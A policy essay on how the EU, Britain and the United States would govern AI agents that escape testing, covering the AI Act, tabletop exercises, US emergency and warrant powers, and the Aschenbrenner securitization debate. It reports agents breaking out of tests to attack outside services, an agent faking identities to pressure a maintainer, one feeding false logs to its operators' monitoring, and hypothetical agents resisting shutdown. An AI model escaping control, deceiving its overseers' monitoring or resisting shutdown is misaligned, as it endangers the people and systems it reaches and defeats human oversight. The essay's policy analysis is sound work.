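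European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in September to bring the leading developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Virkkunen said on 9 October that existing law could deal with rogue AI, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Neither claimed that Europe's survival was at stake or asked for new powers. In Corry's terms this is riskification, and it was easy because the Act already treats loss of control as a risk for companies to manage.

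On the same day, the European Commission held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn as members. The experts worried that developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported.

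The public can see the rules of this process but little of its content. The Commission has not published the companies' answers, and the panel's members have signed declarations of confidentiality. Such secrecy is normal for a regulator handling commercial information. A formal decision, however, would have to give reasons that a court could review.

### Whether the law covers a laboratory test

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-outs began in tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover such work and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." According to the official,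 the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't settle the legal question. Joana Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around putting things on the market. An agent that breaks into a company has affected the market even though no one has offered it for sale. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception was written for planned trials, and the developers had not meant their agents to reach real companies.

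The Commission has two better arguments. It holds that a developer's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", so a released model is still covered while it is being tested. That could cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved, but would not help much with OpenAI's unreleased research model. People familiar with the inquiry also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. That failure would be easier to punish under the Act than the escape itself.

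If the companies win this argument, the AI Act will have much the same gap in its coverage of testing as the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. Both sets of drafters seem to have assumed that dangerous models would reach the public as products.

The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about this and that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Developers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act is unclear about how serious they have to be. Maarten Herbosch, a member of the Scientific Panel, thinks that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that similar incidents in future might not be covered (Herbosch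 (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). For now, companies largely decide what to report, when and how (Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*). The Commission can demand information, but it first has to know that there may have been an incident.

### Armies and intelligence agencies

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, so the drafters had little choice. If a European army built hacking agents like those in the American ECHOTRIBBLE programme, the AI Office would have no authority over how the army tested them. The Act might still not apply if one escaped, because the agent would have gone from an excluded use to no authorized use at all. If an intelligence agency used a commercial model, the Act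 would still cover the model as a commercial product, but not the agency's use of it.

The exclusion also covers much of the response to an outbreak. A member state's cyber command could use its own AI agents to hunt the rogue copies, and the AI Act would not restrict it. National law might, but the 27 member states differ a good deal in how much they let soldiers and spies do and how much the public can find out afterwards.

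### Britain renames its institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 under Rishi Sunak. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The Axios article *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* notes that Britain and the United States had just refused to sign an international declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Some experts Axios interviewed feared that a narrower idea of safety would leave out problems such as biased decisions.

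They were right about bias, because the government said the institute would not focus on it or on freedom of speech. The institute would instead concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. But it kept its research on losing control of AI. Two months after the renaming, it publicly released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether agents can obtain money and computing power, copy their own weights and keep running on other machines. The tests covered most of what an outbreak would require. The models of early 2025 managed many of the separate steps but were not yet a credible threat.

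The institute is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. It had links with intelligence before it was renamed. In 2023 the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. The 2025 announcement added partnerships with the defence ministry's science laboratory and plans for more work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The Paris School would expect such links to bring the habits of intelligence work into the institute over time. So far the institute has continued to publish research, free testing software and some results on particular models, including the joint study of Kimi K3, while withholding details that could help attackers.

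The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so its access depends on good relations with developers. Companies may therefore have less reason to hold back than they do with the AI Office, but the institute also can't stop a release.

In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that Britain's cyber defences were "likely" to be breached and said more had to be done about unauthorized activity by AI agents (Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). The warning is serious, but a minister who expects some attacks to succeed is preparing people to recover from them, whereas a securitizing move would more likely promise to prevent them by any means necessary.

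### The six questions

| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke? | Von der Leyen and Virkkunen | Kyle in 2025, Narayan in 2026 |
| What was under threat? | Human control of AI and users in the EU market, but not survival | Cyber defences and public safety, but not survival |
| What was the named threat? | Models that escape and developers that take too little care | Criminals and attackers in 2025; also unauthorized agents by 2026 |
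| Who accepted the claim? | Parliament and the member states, when they passed the Act; no court has ruled on its use here | Nobody had to, since ministers asked for no exceptional measure |
| Which normal rule did the response break? | None, though some lawyers think the Commission is stretching its powers | None |
| Which agency gained authority? | The AI Office | No clear shift; the institute kept its role |

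### Why civilians stayed in charge

The EU's experience suggests that it helps to adopt a law before an incident. When the break-outs became public, the Commission already had a named office, a list of powers and a date when those powers would take effect. A spokesperson could answer calls for new safeguards by saying that the EU already had "everything in place". That claim was too confident, given the dispute over testing, but it made it hard to argue that the emergency required a different agency.

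The law probably doesn't fully explain why a civilian body keeps its position, because Britain's civilian institute kept its position without a statute. Its funding and expertise may be the reason. It had also worked with the intelligence agencies from the start, so they had less reason to build a rival. CAISI had neither a statute nor much money, and either might have protected it.

A less flattering explanation is that Europe has few frontier models for its agencies to fight over. Virkkunen told Reuters that the most capable models come from the United States and China. Mistral is French, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. An intelligence agency gains most from taking over the testing of frontier models if it can get them before its rivals and use them, but European agencies mostly have to ask for access. When the American export letter cut off Anthropic's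 two newest models in June, Virkkunen could do little more than insist that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026)). Three weeks later, the Commission presented an AI and cybersecurity plan that consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models (Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026)).

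The Commission also has no army or spy service of its own to hand the problem to. This explains part of the EU result but not the British one, since Britain has both.

A British project may help to separate these explanations. Hurel reports that a group of companies plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that the large defence contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK are involved. If the AI Security Institute tests that model and publishes its findings, the lack of an industry will look less important. If the defence ministry decides who may see the model, Britain's openness so far will look more like the result of having had no industry to protect.

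An outbreak would test the AI Act more severely than the break-outs have. The Commission took until December to prepare formal investigations of attacks that became public in July. In an emergency it could act faster, without first hearing the developer, but its powers, like those in the AI Kill Switch Act, would bind only the developer. The AI Office would probably still investigate who was at fault. National police, cybersecurity agencies and armed forces would have to find and remove the copies, and the AI Act does not specify which of them would lead.

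## Simulated outbreaks and the emergency powers a president could use

No company could end an outbreak by stopping its own test runs, the way OpenAI ended its July incident. Officials would have to decide quickly who should act and under which law. Two American research organizations have run exercises in which participants had to make a similar decision.

### RAND's robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in the spring of 2025. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Current and former officials were in the majority only in the fourth run.

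In the first turn, the players learned that someone had attacked driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and that 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody could tell the players who was responsible, and their advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered the attacks an act of war and wanted to preempt any Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. They recognized that a government could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

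They did find some steps that made sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack. Nobody controlled the agents, which did not communicate and had no known motive. They were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories. All four groups wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area, including those that hospitals and rescuers need. All four groups also wanted to work with China and wished that a private channel for this already existed. Two groups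 discussed the public's role, and some players would have asked civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others thought this would wreck equipment that the country would need for its recovery.

The players looked mainly to private companies for help. They thought AI developers employed most of the people who could analyse the agents, and that only the makers and owners of robots and industrial systems could shut those machines down selectively. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that the players wanted but lacked, including backup systems, communications that the agents could not have compromised, and rules of engagement. Neither list includes a safety regulator or a plan for establishing which law would permit a shutdown.

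The exercise was not designed to test whether regulators would become irrelevant in a real outbreak. Every participant played a member of the National Security Council, so a security body was in charge from the start. RAND invited officials from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Its list does not include the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. A civilian agency can also host this kind of exercise. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA's partnership with industry ran one at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, about a cyberattack on an AI system.

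The argument about China is more informative because the players already agreed that they faced an emergency but still could not choose a response until they knew whom to blame. It took five days for the public to learn whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. A similar delay in RAND's game would have covered most of the time between its two turns, while some players were pressing for military moves against China, whose help they would soon need.

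### A crisis at an AI company

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that the American think tank held on 8 April 2025, alongside a technology conference in Washington. Teams played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others. They started with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI developer might have lost control of a system. Later they heard of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence.

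The scenario therefore shifted the players' attention from an accident at an American company to a foreign rival, and officials in a real crisis might make the same shift without noticing. The institute reports that the teams argued over how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed. It does not report what they decided. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual".

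The institute ran a second exercise in June 2025. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the two exercises confirmed that policymakers knew too little about losing control of AI. But the institute's working group had already believed this before the exercises, and the organizers wrote the scenario.

Their 2026 report is based on a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven kinds of worrying behaviour, such as deception and the unauthorized acquisition of resources, and sets warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 5 means that controls have failed and large-scale harm is occurring, so it would include a serious outbreak. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put that summer's incidents at Level 2.

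The Level 2 rating is debatable. The incident that most worried the think tank occurred in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The think tank counted three kinds of worrying behaviour in this case, and its scale lists a combination of three or more under Level 4. Level 2 is still defensible if Level 4 requires all of its conditions, which include widespread incidents and measurable harm. If a government tied emergency powers to such a scale, the people who assigned the level would also determine which powers were available.

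Players in Europe had similar trouble. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which criminals exploited a fictional, government-funded AI model. The players struggled to say when a growing number of cyberattacks became a national crisis. They also saw that acting against the developer would mean admitting the government's own failure.

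### What the exercises can prove

An exercise can show that informed people could not find a plan, list or telephone number they needed. That is useful evidence, and it agrees with a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Respondents named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against threats from AI.

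Exercises are very weak evidence of what a government would do. RAND's players had two hours, no preparation and nothing at stake, and the organizers adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. RAND presents the exercise as a way to explore a poorly understood problem, and plans more runs before judging which policies are best. The players also knew from the start that something was badly wrong. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the models, so a real outbreak might go unnoticed for weeks.

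### Agents that keep themselves running

*Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a report by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the step beyond the 2026 break-outs. Hermes (2026) summarizes its argument in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post written by an AI agent. The report distinguishes persistent agents, which escape human control but still pursue a fixed task, from sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. A sovereign agent must at least be able to keep itself hosted and change its own goals. More dangerous ones would also acquire resources, multiply, coordinate, resist shutdown and improve themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent at most.

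Whether an agent is persistent or sovereign affects which government agency should respond. A persistent agent may stop when it has finished its task or lost access to it, so the developer and the police might be able to handle it. A sovereign agent would keep looking for new servers, so someone would have to keep searching for it.

CNAS proposes a body of companies and officials modelled on the Conficker Working Group, mandatory incident reporting, and liability for anyone who releases a sovereign agent. Hermes mentions no agency that CNAS would put in charge. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) presented the report as a warning about national security, but these remedies belong mostly to ordinary politics.

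Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Microsoft, internet registries and security researchers worked out which web addresses it would contact for instructions and blocked them, which largely cut off its author. They had no authority to clean other people's computers, and millions stayed infected for years. Blocking addresses in this way would not stop an agent that needs no instructions. But the agent would need somewhere to run and probably money to pay for it, so hosting and payment companies could refuse to serve it, much as the registries blocked Conficker's addresses. They could also act faster than any government. But nobody elects these companies, and Hansen and Nissenbaum would probably recognize technification in a plan that leaves so much to experts and companies.

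### The powers within reach

A president who wanted to do more would have to find a law that allowed it. The main candidates are laws Congress wrote for wars, sanctions, shortages and crime.

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What review applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president | A declaration; the act does not define "emergency" | Congress can vote to end it, subject to a veto; courts rarely question the declaration |
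| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president, usually acting through the Treasury or Commerce | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | Congress, as above; courts can rule that a measure goes beyond the act |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president, through Commerce, Defense and other departments | A judgment that an order serves the national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | Courts, which usually defer; most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it |
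| Wartime communications power (47 U.S.C. 606) | The president | For wired networks, a proclamation of war or a threat of war; for radio, any proclaimed national emergency | No special procedure; companies could sue, and the government owes them compensation |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | A transfer of controlled technology abroad or to a foreigner | Appeals within the department; the law rules out most ordinary lawsuits |
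| Criminal warrants | A judge, at the request of the FBI or prosecutors | Probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime | The judge beforehand; owners and defendants afterwards |
| Military cyber operations abroad | The president and the defense secretary, through Cyber Command | Their authorization, to defend the country or its allies | Congressional defence committees, within 48 hours of a sensitive operation; courts almost never |

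When a president declares an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, the powers he gains come from well over a hundred other laws, and he has to specify which provisions he is using. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end it sooner against his wishes, because he can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

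The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is probably the most useful of these laws against rogue agents running on rented servers. It lets the president freeze foreign property and forbid transactions in which foreigners have an interest. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign hacking in 2015, and later presidents have kept renewing it. Trump used the same emergency in January 2021 to order rules that would make American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers, and Commerce proposed such rules in 2024. But the act applies only to threats that come substantially from abroad, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that an American company built and that escaped from a test in the United States.

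Judges have also enforced limits on the act. In 2020 they blocked Trump's attempt to use it to ban TikTok, partly because it exempts "informational materials". In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs. Trump had first imposed them about a year earlier, which shows how long a president can use a doubtful power before the Court stops him.

The government could use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to a developer's engineers or a cloud company's computers, but the act does not clearly authorize it to order a server switched off.

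Section 606 of the Communications Act looks more like an internet "kill switch". Its power over wired networks dates from the weeks after Pearl Harbor, and no president has used it to shut down part of the internet. The president would first have to proclaim a war or the threat of one. No court has considered whether software that belongs to no state can create a threat of war.

Warrants are the only power in the table that requires advance approval from outside the executive branch. In the theory's terms, the FBI has to persuade an audience before it acts. The audience for the military operation is a few officials, and Congress learns of the operation afterwards.

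### One model in three places

Suppose copies of one model are running on rented servers in Virginia, on hijacked home computers in twenty states, and in a data centre abroad. The model's American developer has no control over any of them.

The hosting company in Virginia could delete the copies that afternoon without an order, because customers who pay with stolen money have broken their contracts. If the company refused or could not be sure which customers were agents, the FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to seize the servers, or the Justice Department could seek an injunction.

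*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased space in a data centre. The agent gets into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

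They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough, and that if companies refuse to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even a valid order might fail, because in two recent cases data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup generators. They add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can move elsewhere faster than officials can find it.

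The military could do little in Virginia on its own authority, because the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using the armed forces to enforce the law at home. But the act would allow the Pentagon to lend the FBI equipment and experts, and the NSA might well have the best tools for the job. In that case, the FBI would obtain the warrant and an intelligence agency would provide much of the expertise.

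The FBI has the clearest precedents for acting on the home computers. Since 2016, a single judge has been able to authorize remote searches in some hacking cases where the damaged computers are in five or more judicial districts. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of mail servers without telling the owners first. Around the start of 2024 it removed Chinese hackers' software from hundreds of American routers in much the same way. The FBI did not repair the weakness that had let the hackers in, and a router could become infected again after a restart. If an agent were still looking for machines, the FBI might have to repeat the operation every day.

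The FBI would also face a difficulty it did not have with the Chinese hackers, because a warrant requires evidence of a crime and an accidental escape may not be one. Hawley and Murphy want to close this gap. In the first days, investigators could probably get a warrant on the suspicion that somebody had released the agents deliberately. If the escape turned out to be an accident, the legal basis for later warrants would weaken just as officials understood the problem better.

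An American warrant generally has no force in a foreign data centre. In a friendly country, the FBI could ask the local police to seize the machines, but some governments might hesitate. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that the main foreign reaction to Washington's order against Anthropic's Fable in June was alarm that the United States held a "kill switch" over AI. If the host government refused or was too slow, the Treasury could impose sanctions on the data centre's owner, but that wouldn't delete the agent. That leaves Cyber Command, which could break in and wipe the agent's copies. American law treats such secret operations as a traditional military activity, so they don't need the written presidential finding that a covert CIA operation requires. The host country might still regard the intrusion as a breach of its sovereignty.

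An AI safety regulator would have no power to remove the copies from any of the three places. CAISI could analyse the model and advise the FBI, if the developer or the FBI gave it a copy. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to protect their own networks, but it can only warn homeowners and private companies. A 2025 California law requires only frontier developers to report serious safety incidents, and the shutdown bills in Congress would also apply only to developers.

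### Which way the law leans

Existing law favours the FBI and the courts over safety regulators at home, and Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies abroad when the host government won't help. This would be true even if no politician called rogue AI agents a threat to survival. The domestic response is still ordinary politics, because a judge decides first and the computers' owners can object later. The lack of a strong AI regulator explains only part of the preference for security agencies, since a country that had one would probably also want police to be the ones entering other people's computers.

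The wording of the statutes may matter more than the agencies they name. A president can use the economic powers by declaring a foreign threat, and can take control of wired networks by declaring a threat of war. The FBI can get a warrant by alleging a crime. These laws are of little use to an official who says that an American product escaped by accident, although the 2026 break-outs suggest that this is a likely way for an outbreak to begin. Officials who need to act quickly therefore have a legal reason to describe the event as an attack. Copies in a foreign data centre would make that description easier to defend, since lawyers could argue that much of the threat now came from abroad.

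Congress could remove this incentive with a statute that covered accidental escapes, named the agency that may order hosts and network companies to remove copies, and required a judge's approval within a day or two. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Until Congress acts, the quickest lawful response will usually come from a hosting company enforcing its own terms of service.

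## Situational Awareness and its critics: the 2024 debate among safety researchers

AI safety researchers have been arguing since June 2024 about whether to welcome a large role for security agencies. That month, *Situational Awareness*, by a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the national security state would take charge of the most advanced AI and called this the only sane option. In July, a critic responded using securitization theory.

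### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said the company had treated his request for outside experts' comments on a safety document as a leak, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. On 4 June he released a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. He also launched an investment fund for AGI.

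Aschenbrenner (2024) thought AGI could arrive by 2027. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, with AI systems taking over AI research and quickly producing superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that this timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The political forecast depends less on the timetable than it seems to, because officials only have to believe that superintelligence is close.

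Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in "The Project", a late chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that there would be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He compared the path to it with the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid for weeks, then shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. He expected AI to alarm them in the same way after a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems on its own, or after the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American AI labs. He thought the mood in Washington would darken in 2026 or 2027.

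In the government AI project that Leopold Aschenbrenner described, AI companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, without necessarily being nationalized. They would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since the Manhattan Project had hidden its work from Congress.

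Aschenbrenner favoured government control mainly because he feared theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and he thought no private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. Protecting the weights would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, rooms built for classified work and guards at the data centres, much of which only a government could provide. He also thought it absurd to let a chief executive command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He argued that constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders had restrained governments for centuries, while the AI companies' special governance arrangements had collapsed at their first test.

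Aschenbrenner argued that safety depended on a lead over China. Competing companies would rush through the intelligence explosion, but a country one or two years ahead, rather than a month or two, could stop for six months to check that its next model was under control. Such a lead would also let the United States offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects. He feared that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a period he compared to fighting a war. The chapter treats rogue AI as one more job for the project, which would need tools to shut down systems that escaped through other people's carelessness.

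"Situational Awareness" makes a securitizing move. The referent object is the United States and its allies, since Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The main threat is China, and the exceptional measures include secrecy and a merger of competing companies. Fortune (2025) compares the essay with the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to warn Washington's elite about the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was a prediction, "not normative, but descriptive".

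### Sears on why great powers fail

The critic took the case against him from Nathan Sears, who asked in his doctoral thesis why states do so little about dangers that could destroy everyone, including themselves. Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, the day after presenting the argument at a conference. An online obituary, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces his abstract.

No world body can act for humanity, so Sears focused on the great powers. He thought their leaders face two competing accounts of danger. In "humanity securitization", the technology itself threatens everyone, and states protect themselves by holding back together. In "national securitization", the threat is a rival state, so each state tries to get the technology first. When the national account prevails, macrosecuritization fails. According to Sears, which account prevails depends partly on how stable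 the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the state, and what leaders believe about the threat.

One of his three detailed cases is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, which ran alongside the domestic fight over the Atomic Energy Act. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the search for a policy back to 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that the United Nations ensure atomic energy was used only for peaceful purposes (*Struggling with The Bomb*, 2025). In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with many of its ideas supplied by Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, because inspectors could never be sure of catching a country that misused its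 own.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN. Baruch added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and presented it in June 1946. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the new authority was working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks. Either order left one side exposed while it waited for the other to act. In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further against a Soviet veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

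Sears also examined nine other cases. Four of the ten count as at least partial successes.

| Case | Outcome | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Built national arsenals |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partial success | Signed a treaty in 1968 that slowed the spread |
| Biological weapons | Partial success | Banned them in 1972, without inspections |
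| Ozone hole | Success | Phased out the chemicals responsible from 1987 |
| Nuclear winter | Partial success | Cut the largest arsenals, for several reasons |
| Global warming | Failure | Signed agreements while emissions rose |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | No nuclear-armed state joined the 2017 treaty |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Declared emergencies, with few emergency measures |
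| Loss of biodiversity | Failure | Missed most of their targets |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure up to 2023 | Treated it mainly as a source of national power |

In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) applies the argument to nuclear policy. He thinks the strategic habits of rival powers have justified deterrence and obscured the alternative.

### Framing or rivalry?

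National framing and failure often occur together in Sears's cases, but rivalry between great powers could cause both, so the cases don't show that the framing causes the failure.

The 1946 case fits the second explanation fairly well. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a journal article that builds on Sears, Matthew Rendall says that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was, and by the time they agreed, institutions depended on it. A better American speech would probably have had little effect on Soviet policy.

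But rivalry alone doesn't explain the other cases, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on treaties about nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War. How much states had to give up may explain more. President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union went on making them in secret after it signed the ban. States also failed on climate and biodiversity without much talk of national security, so other obstacles, such as economic costs, can be enough. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) criticizes existing explanations of such failures as ad hoc and looks instead at how speakers describe the time humanity has left.

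Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, raise a more basic difficulty. Sears thought it inconsistent for a state that wants to survive to tolerate a threat to all humanity, because no state can outlive the species. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders believe that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance that they will lose control of it and humanity will not survive. They also believe that if they don't build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and they consider Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control. If they care only about national survival, they will build it, even though they understand the threat to humanity. Framing could still matter, because somebody has to persuade them that living under a rival's dominance would be as bad as extinction.

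Framing probably matters most when the facts are unclear and restraint carries little risk. RAND's simulated outbreak offers limited evidence for this, since players changed their advice about China depending on the suspect, even though the attacks were the same.

### Futerman's reply

Gideon Futerman, who later wrote *The Manhattan Trap* with Corin Katzke, applied Sears's thesis to Aschenbrenner in an online essay in July 2024. He argued that Aschenbrenner promoted the same account of danger that had led great powers to fail before. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and 6 of "humanity". Of 7 uses of "existential", 3 referred to the race with China, and only 1 clearly meant a danger from AI to everyone. The counts are a fairly good measure of emphasis, but they make Aschenbrenner seem less worried about AI than he was, since he also warned that things could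 "very easily go off the rails" during an intelligence explosion.

Futerman mainly objected that the essay was performative, like Austin's example of a wedding vow, because it helped create the situation it claimed to describe. If AGI would cost trillions of dollars, only a government that feared for its survival would pay for it. Without that fear, the project might never start, AGI would take longer, and states would lose little by giving it up. On this view, Aschenbrenner was campaigning for a future he called inevitable. Futerman also found Aschenbrenner's case against a pause circular, because Aschenbrenner ruled out a pause on security grounds and then used the lack of a pause to support his security programme.

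Futerman also doubted that a government would ever use its lead to work on safety. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s American officials believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist. Officials who think survival depends on staying ahead will find reasons not to slow down. A secret project would also sideline safety researchers, as the government had sidelined scientists who wanted limits on the bomb. But he thought researchers could influence the outcome, because scientists had helped persuade governments to act on the ozone hole, and several people from the AI safety community already held senior posts.

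His preferred alternative was humanity securitization. He also pointed out that testing, technical standards and legal duties on developers need no securitization, and that a national race would put these measures at risk. He was less clear about whether securitization on behalf of humanity would leave room for that ordinary work. Hobson and Corry had already observed that making humanity the thing to protect is itself a securitizing move.

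### The readers' objections

The best objections came from people who replied to the essay online. Futerman had written that national securitization was dangerous by definition because Sears had shown that it led to macrosecuritization failure. A reader answered that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Sears's definition of failure already includes failing to reduce the danger, so calling failure dangerous adds nothing. Futerman admitted that he had worded the point badly. He said he needed to show that the national account causes the failure, and added that states might act effectively even when macrosecuritization fails. He was right to make the causal claim instead, but his argument then depends on Sears's cases, where the evidence about cause is mixed.

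The same reader argued that national security officials might be the only people who could persuade a Republican government to take AI safety seriously. Donald Trump looked likely to win the election, and his running mate, JD Vance, seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause. Futerman replied that Republicans cared about other things as well, and that the poor prospects for humanity securitization did not make national securitization any safer. The reader clarified that he was proposing to talk to security officials, not to start a Manhattan Project, but conceded that he expected such talks to lead more or less inevitably to one.

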